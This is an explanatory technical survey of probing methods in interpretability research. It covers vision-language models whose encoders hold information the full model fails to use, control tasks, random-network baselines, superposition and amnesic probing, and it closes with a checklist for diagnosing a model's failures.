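Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did not train a probe for five of the six tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*. Three of these involve matching a marked point in one image to one of four points, labelled A to D, in a second image. The team took the encoder's vector for the patch at each point and chose the option whose vector was most similar to the marked point's. For art style and for finding the odd object out, they compared whole images in a similar way. Only the depth task, judging which of two objects is closer, needed a trained component.

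They tested four encoders, each connected to the language model Vicuna. The encoders' weights stayed frozen, so both methods used identical vectors. The results for DINOv2 show the size of the gap:

| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same part of a similar object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| same point in a changed view or light | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
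| part with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| closer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| odd object out | 25% to 33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On several tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, so it was making little use of the image. DINOv2 gave the best readout on five of the six tasks but did not produce the best full model on any of them. A developer who chose an encoder by the full model's answers would therefore have rejected DINOv2, even though it had the most useful features.

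The gap still overstates the language model's share of the failure in the first three tasks. The readout received the coordinates of the points, while the full model had to find the points and their letters in the image before comparing them. The other tasks had no labelled points to find, and the gap remained but was smaller, averaging about 22 percentage points compared with 41 in the first three. Some scores are also well below chance, which suggests the model sometimes named none of the options or the correct letters were unevenly distributed.

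Another reason for caution is that the language models in these four systems were also frozen, according to the paper, so only the projector had learned from images. A language model's failure to use images is less surprising if it was never trained on any. However, the same kind of gap appeared in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the system. The exception was InternVL on tasks where the readout itself was poor, and the language model could not compensate for it.

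Fu and colleagues also applied the readout inside the projector and the language model. Accuracy generally did not decline through the layers, though for DINOv2 it fell sharply in the last layer on two tasks. They point out that a failed readout would not have proved the information was gone, because the language model might read it in another way.

#### Training one stage at a time

The team next tested whether training would help. They first kept every weight fixed and trained up to ten vectors added to the prompt, using 1,000 examples of each task. This improved accuracy only slightly, so a badly worded question was probably not the main problem.

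They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million adjustable parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. On the matching tasks, this training also made the model attend more to the marked points and their letters, which fits the idea that finding them was part of the difficulty.

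The distribution of answers changed too. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions p and q are:

TV = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the four letters are equally often correct, a model that always answers A has a distance of 0.75. For matching points between changed views, the distance was originally 0.494. It was 0.500 after training the encoder, 0.364 after training the projector, and 0.121 after training the language model.

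These experiments train the system on the task, as the probe was trained, and the improvement suggests that lack of training caused at least part of the gap. They also show where training helps most, but they are weaker evidence of which stage was originally at fault, because a language model is a large network close to the output and might learn to compensate for a defect in an earlier stage. The untrained readouts make that less likely here, since they show that the encoder's vectors already contained much of the answer.

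### Which colour belongs to which object

CLIP on its own has no language model. It produces one vector for an image and one for a caption, and their inner product is the score for how well they match. Koishigarina and colleagues found that colour probes on CLIP were accurate for both images and text, and they also tested this matching step. For example, given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Its accuracy on three data sets was between 0.50 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50.

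The probes' accuracy is less impressive when compared with 0.5 instead of the chance level of 0.12. The higher baseline is better because an embedding that only listed the two colours would let a probe name the right one half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to produce such a list without linking colours to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, so some of the links survived although the training did not require them. Probes on CLIP reached 0.96 for images, which is a clear improvement on this control, and 1.00 for text, which is a smaller improvement.

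A second test does not depend on naming colours. The team filled images with green spheres and red cubes, and added a red sphere to half of them. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same for both halves. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings told the two halves apart more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in an image, while matching the images to captions stayed at chance.

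So each embedding contains the links between colours and objects, but the inner product does not use them. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers in each embedding are available to encode the link:

| Input | Orange square, blue triangle | Blue square, orange triangle |
|---|---|---|
| image | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| caption | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A probe can read the link from the first number of the image vector or the second number of the caption vector. But the inner product of either image with either caption is 0, so CLIP gives both captions the same score. Swapping the two numbers in each caption vector fixes this, giving the correct caption for the first image a score of 1 and the wrong one a score of −1.

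Koishigarina and colleagues learned a repair of this kind. They left both encoders frozen and multiplied the text embedding by a matrix A before the comparison:

score = ⟨f_image, A·f_text⟩

They trained A on images with their correct captions and with captions that had the colours swapped. Accuracy rose to between 0.94 and 0.97 on pairings of colour and object absent from training. The weights of the image and text probes also became more alike, as expected from the example. Their cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75 on one data set.

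This result addresses the objection about extra training more directly than the probes do. The matrix was trained on the task, but it could only transform what the text encoder had already produced, and it worked on new pairings. The matching step was therefore at fault, and the encoders did not need retraining. However, the altered CLIP was slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

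It also worked less well on ordinary photographs. Training on captioned photographs raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74 on a test that swaps parts of a caption. Real captions describe more than colours and shapes, and a single matrix may not be able to align all of it.

### Later results on newer models

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked models to follow coloured paths on a simplified subway map, and newer open models still fail at tasks of this kind. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) investigates these failures in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B by applying linear probes to the encoder and to the visual tokens inside the language model. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probes LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on diagrams and finds information inside the models that their answers do not reflect.

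*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 images to which Qwen3-VL responded only weakly. It tests whether linear probes on the encoders of six models can distinguish altered versions of these images from the originals. Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.02 higher, so the linear probes could extract nearly all of the signal that the nonlinear ones found. But detecting that an image has changed is easier than knowing how the change affects the answer, so even a perfect score would not show that the encoder had supplied everything the language model needed.

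Two other works avoid training a probe on the task. *Encoded but Unused* ranks the words in the language model's vocabulary that each visual token's activations support most strongly at each layer. This comes closer to showing what the language model could use than a trained probe does, though it may miss visual details that no single word describes. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) found that deeper layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. They used this attention to mask the image so that the relevant part stood out. Accuracy rose in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training, so at least some of the earlier errors came from poor use of available evidence.

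Timing may explain some of these errors. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues studied questions that require a model to recognize something in an image and then recall a fact about it. If the model identifies the object only in its later layers, the earlier layers that would normally retrieve the fact have already run. A probe could then find the object's identity, but only in layers too late for the model to use it to retrieve the fact.

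A vision-language model can lose visual detail before it reaches the language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study of two connectors that compress the image into a small set of vectors. Neither preserved fine spatial detail, so training the language model could not have recovered it. In other cases, the language model improves on the visual features it receives. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, switched off parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP and concluded that the language model can enrich weak features by combining them with their context.

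Researchers should also run their probes without the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that probes can otherwise exaggerate how much a model's activations depend on the image. In the depth task of Fu and colleagues, the full model with DINOv2 scored 59.7% with a blank image. A probe that reached 60% on that model's answer tokens might therefore be detecting a guess the model made from the question alone.

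## What a probe's success or failure says about a network's representation

An internal probe's accuracy depends on the probe and the input as well as on the network. A probe can read an attribute accurately from a network with random weights, miss an attribute that the network represents, or find one that doesn't affect the network's output. A researcher looking for the limiting attribute inside a network needs different evidence to rule out each of these mistakes.

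### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the layers of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe on the first layer chose the correct tag out of 45 for 97.2% of words. But many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by memorizing each word's usual tag.

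A control task measures how easily a probe can memorize. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Layer | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
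| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer was barely more accurate than the linear one, and it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

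The last row is a random-network baseline. The probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the probe on the untrained layers, which by itself would suggest that the layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But its selectivity is 10.8 points higher, which suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

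*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task simply memorizes each word's tag, so the task may be a poor match for language. Selectivity is therefore better treated as a test for one shortcut, memorization, than as a general measure of a probe's quality.

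With coloured shapes, a probe could memorize combinations of shape, size and colour instead of learning each attribute separately. If the eight combinations are the corners of a cube, there are 70 ways to label four corners A and the other four B. If a layer has one independent direction for each attribute and nothing else, a flat boundary can separate only 14 of these labellings, and six of those divide the corners by shape, size or colour alone. If a linear probe can learn nearly all 70, the layer lets it pick out individual combinations, so a high score for colour does not show that colour has its own direction.

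Researchers can also design the control to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so only position still predicts the label. All 50 probes at the main layers score higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

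The same idea works for colour. If most blue objects in a probe's training set are circles, a researcher can shuffle the colour labels among the circles and, separately, among the triangles. If a probe trained on the real labels is more accurate than one trained on the shuffled labels, it is using information other than shape.

### Why a random network allows a linear readout

Recall the two-number code for colour that no linear probe could read, with red images at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and blue images at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Now add a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum

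x₁ + x₂ − 2 × (new unit)

is 0 for both red images and 1 for both blue ones, so a linear probe succeeds. The new unit did not have to learn anything about colour. A wide random network contains many units that bend the input in different ways, and a probe can search among them for a useful mixture.

Kutluozen and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let ψ₁, …, ψ_d be random features of an image x. If an attribute z is a smooth enough function of the image, it equals the average of β(ω)ψ_ω(x) over all possible random features ω, for some set of weights β. A probe with d features can approximate this average by

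z(x) ≈ (1/d) Σᵢ βᵢψᵢ(x)

The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is an upper limit on the size of the features, R measures how complicated the attribute is to build from them, and d is the number of features. Doubling d halves the bound. The result guarantees that a wide enough network has a good linear readout, but not that a few hundred features are enough or that a probe trained on limited data will find the readout.

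The team therefore tested the idea in a simulation. They drew two attributes at random, passed them through 256 fixed cosine functions and fed the results to a small network. Forward R², the share of variation in the attributes that a linear probe explains, was close to 1 for networks with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide. At 1,024 units, forward R² was 1.000 for both random and trained networks.

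### Measuring how much of the network an attribute explains

To tell these networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the activations from the attributes, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units with equal variance. Three carry shape, size and colour, and the other 97 carry something unrelated. A forward probe predicts all three attributes perfectly, but the attributes explain only 3% of the variance in the activations, so reverse R² is 0.03.

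In the simulation, reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network. For trained networks, it was 0.78 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.99 with it. The team suggests that reading faint signals incurs a larger penalty, since a readout needs large weights to amplify them. Training therefore pushes the attributes into the directions where activations vary most.

Three attributes cannot explain all the variance in a layer that varies in 100 directions. Reverse R² can be at most the share of variance in the layer's top k principal components, where k is the number of independent attribute values. The team also reports reverse R² as a fraction of this maximum.

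Spectral concentration measures how closely the layer's main directions follow the attributes. The researchers take the same number of leading components, rescale them to equal variance and average the share of each component's variance that the attributes explain.

For their third measure, the team built SVG-World, a set of 10,000 simple scenes drawn in each of two visual styles. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the positions vary in the same way in both styles. A probe trained on one style can therefore be tested on the other to see whether what it learned about position applies beyond the style it was trained on.

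These are the results for one size of the image encoder DINOv3 on the 12 position values:

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| forward R², fixed penalty on the probe's weights | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| correlation between predicted and true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

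The difference between the top two rows shows that a random baseline can exaggerate the benefit of training. Random features vary much less than trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and a fixed penalty on the weights constrains that probe more. Tuning the penalty cut the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25. Most of the remaining benefit came from the animals, which are small and hard to locate with random features.

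The other measures show a clearer benefit, but reverse R² is far below 1. In one of the two styles, the trained encoder reached 35% of its ceiling and the random encoder reached 5%. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies between a random feature map and a network organized mainly around the attributes.

#### Limits of these measures

Low scores show that the chosen attributes do not linearly account for most of a layer's variance. The network may still have learned those attributes and may use them, because an attribute scores low if it is encoded along a curve or in a direction with little variance. Within the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger models probably represent more things besides position.

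The transfer test does not always distinguish trained networks from random ones either. CLIP's correlation in the new style was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones. ResNet-50 did better with random weights (0.46) than with trained ones (0.27).

High scores can mislead too, especially on simple pictures. On Shapes3D, which shows rendered objects in coloured rooms, forward R² was 0.96 for both trained and random DINOv3, and 0.998 for the raw pixels. With half of the combinations of two attributes left out of its training set, the probe still scored 0.95 on the trained encoder and 0.96 on the random one. Success on held-out combinations is therefore not enough to show that training organized the attributes.

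On this data set, reverse R² was even higher for the random encoder (0.67) than for the trained one (0.11). A random encoder can stay close to its input, and a few attributes account for much of the variation in such simple pictures. Reverse R² for raw pixels was 0.84. But when the team coded every attribute as a plain number, including hue and shape, the trained encoder scored slightly higher than the random one.

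In the 2023 diffusion model, the requested colour enters the second half of the network directly, so a probe could probably read the request for blue there even before training. If a probe found "blue" in those layers while the model still drew red triangles when asked for small blue ones, that would show that the request reached those layers, but not that the network had learned to use it. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the probe's score comes from the architecture alone.

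### Attributes that a linear probe cannot read

A failed probe can also mislead when a layer is in superposition, with more features than dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that are linearly represented from those that are linearly accessible. If a layer's activations are y = Wz, where z lists the feature values and W holds one direction for each feature, every feature is linearly represented. A feature is linearly accessible only if some weighted sum of the entries of y recovers it.

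Suppose a layer with two units represents a large red circle as (0, 0). Changing the circle to a triangle adds (4, 0), making the object small adds (0, 4), and making it blue adds (3, 3). A researcher trains a colour probe on the four training corners of the cube. The boundary that separates red from blue with the widest gap lies where the two units' values add up to 5.

| Combination | Used to train the probe | Activations | Sum | Probe's answer |
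|---|---|---|---|---|
| large red circle | yes | (0, 0) | 0 | red |
| large red triangle | yes | (4, 0) | 4 | red |
| small red circle | yes | (0, 4) | 4 | red |
| large blue circle | yes | (3, 3) | 6 | blue |
| small red triangle | no | (4, 4) | 8 | blue |
| large blue triangle | no | (7, 3) | 10 | blue |
| small blue circle | no | (3, 7) | 10 | blue |
| small blue triangle | no | (7, 7) | 14 | blue |

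The probe makes no mistakes in training but classifies the small red triangle as blue. In the training set, which had no small triangles, only blue moved the activations past the boundary. Being small and being a triangle together move them even further.

Adding the missing combinations to the probe's training set would not solve the problem, because (4, 4) lies inside the square formed by the four blue points. No straight line can separate it from them. The activations still determine the colour, since they differ for all eight combinations. A program that tried every sum of the three changes would find that only "triangle" plus "small" gives (4, 4). Shape and size are linearly accessible, because the first number is above 3.5 only for triangles and the second only for small objects. Someone who relied on linear probes, even ones trained on all eight combinations, would wrongly conclude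 that the layer had lost the colour information.

#### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

In large networks, superposition is plausible because only a few of the many possible features are active at once. If at most k of n features are active, a nonlinear method can recover them from a number of dimensions that grows like k log(n/k). A linear readout with limited error needs a number that grows like

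(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million features, with 100 active at a time, requires about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show the scale of the difference rather than exact thresholds.

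Among nonlinear methods, they favour sparse coding, which searches for a small set of features that reproduces each activation vector. In simulations with up to 10,000 features, they trained classifiers on some combinations of active features and tested them on others. When the search was given the true direction of every feature, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, regardless of the number of features. The activations therefore still contained the information, even where linear probes did much worse.

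In practice, nobody knows the true directions. When the search had to learn them from data, it scored 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were more features. Sparse autoencoders are a popular and faster alternative that learns the directions together with a network to detect them, but they had no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly.

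The team also classified texts from the activations of two language models. Sparse coding averaged 92.4% against 92.2% for linear probes on Pythia-70M, and 95.8% against 95.6% on Gemma-2-2B. But these tests did not hold out combinations of concepts, so the evidence that superposition makes linear probes fail on new combinations comes from the simulations. How often this happens in real networks is unknown.

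#### Whether this applies to three attributes

The task with shape, size and colour does not require superposition, since it has only three features and Okawa and colleagues tried layers with 64 to 512 channels. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, and no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others, any attribute that is linearly separable in the list of features is also linearly separable in the activations.

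Superposition is still possible. A diffusion model must also represent noise, edges and position, so a layer could have more features than channels. Training might also produce overlapping directions even when the layer has room for separate ones. But if a linear probe fails on such a simple task, it is more likely that the layer is not additive or that the probe was trained on too few combinations to find the right boundary.

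A nonlinear probe can help decide, since it could draw a boundary around (4, 4) in the example. But Hewitt and Liang found that such probes also memorize more easily, so a nonlinear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails needs its own control task.

### Attributes that the network does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that an attribute is available. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether the network also needs that attribute. They trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, and repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural)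 of the subject and of the object.

| Property | Probe accuracy after training on ordinary pairs | Probe accuracy when the property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

These results are for one of the four types of model, and guessing would give 50%. The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model with its task.

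Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but was again nearly the same for both kinds of training.

One limitation is that training does not push a model to remove a property that never varies. The experiment shows that a probe can score high even when the property isn't useful, but it doesn't show that the models trained on ordinary pairs ignored tense.

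In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues tested a property that did vary. They trained models to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower in networks with smaller hidden layers, which may have less room for irrelevant information. Probing a small generator might therefore produce fewer false leads of this kind than probing a large one.

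### Removing an attribute to see whether the output changes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property and measuring the damage. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They first trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last layer, then removed the direction it relied on. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with

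h′ = h − (w·h)w

They trained another classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always choosing the most common value. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT's original accuracy was about 94%, because in this experiment it could see the words that it had to predict.

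| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
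| part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find where phrases began and ended, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did, so BERT probably relied on that information to predict words. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property reduced word accuracy, although six properties are too few to establish much.

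The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So the information may have played a small part in BERT's predictions.

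#### What else an erasure removes

The last row of the table shows the main objection to this method. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer. Removing 738 random directions hurt accuracy almost as much, so the collapse is weak evidence that BERT used grammatical roles.

Erasing even one direction can also remove information about other attributes. In the two-unit example, the colour probe relies on the sum of the two numbers. Removing that direction leaves only the difference between them, which is 4 for a large triangle, −4 for a small circle, and 0 for both a large circle and a small triangle. A later stage that used only shape and size could no longer tell large circles from small triangles, and a researcher who saw it fail might wrongly conclude that it had used colour.

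Removing random directions does not catch this mistake, because the problem is the researcher's choice of direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to between 92.7% and 97.3% for five of the six properties. For grammatical role it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other useful information as well. Retraining can improve accuracy by a few points, which makes the recoveries look slightly better than they were.

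Later work found the problem was wider. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to unrelated features even in a setup designed to favour the intended one. Any method that removes what a probe relies on will also remove some of those features. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal did more damage than the original procedure in two of three cases, which leaves no evidence that the model used those properties. Random removal did not do more damage than two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes the differences between the average activations for each value of a property, and LEACE looks for the smallest change that prevents a linear classifier from detecting the property.

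#### Replacing a value instead of erasing it

Erasure is also less informative than replacement for a generator with a limiting attribute. If a model already draws small blue triangles in red, removing colour from its activations may change nothing, whether or not it uses colour in other requests. The researcher can instead change "red" to "blue" in the activations for a small triangle, then do the same for a small circle. If only the circle changes colour, the network uses that signal for circles but not for triangles. The edited requests for small blue circles similarly showed an ability that ordinary requests did not.

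*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) also favours replacing a property's value over erasing it. It scores interventions on completeness, which measures how fully they change the intended property, and selectivity, which measures how little they change other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for the gap between real and control tasks.) Every method it tested gave up some of one to gain more of the other, but replacement was more complete and more reliable overall. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that an intervention strong enough to change every trace of a property may also damage the rest of the representation, so stronger methods are not automatically better.

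*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculates selectivity from a second probe, which reads a property that should stay the same. If p is that probe's output before the intervention and q its output afterwards,

selectivity = 1 − TV(p, q) / m(p)

TV is the total variation distance, and m(p) is the largest value it could take. Suppose a researcher changes an object's colour in the activations, and the shape probe's probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is 0.2 and its maximum is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. The combined score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. If the colour change was complete, completeness is 1 and the combined score is about 0.88.

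The paper's method changed the intended property completely in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and was more reliable than three older methods on most of the language tasks. These scores depend on probes, which can misidentify what changed. In an image generator, researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking the finished pictures. If an edit meant to turn a triangle blue also turns it into a circle, output probes will detect the damage as long as the pictures are clear enough.

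### Checks for a diagnosis by internal probe

Before blaming colour for a failure on small blue triangles, a researcher who probes a network's hidden layers should run these checks:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the same probe, with a newly tuned penalty, on an untrained copy of the network and on its raw inputs. | crediting training with information that the input or the architecture supplies |
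| Train the probe on control labels that only the suspected shortcut can predict. | mistaking a memorized combination or a correlated attribute for colour |
| Leave small blue triangles out of the probe's training set, then score each attribute on them separately. | trusting a colour rule that works only on familiar combinations |
| If the linear probe fails, try a nonlinear one with its own control task. | declaring colour absent when a weighted sum cannot extract it |
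| Replace one colour with the other in the activations and look at the pictures, for triangles as well as circles. | assuming that the network uses every attribute a probe can find |
| Make random changes of the same size, and measure shape and size after every edit. | mistaking general damage for evidence that the network uses colour |
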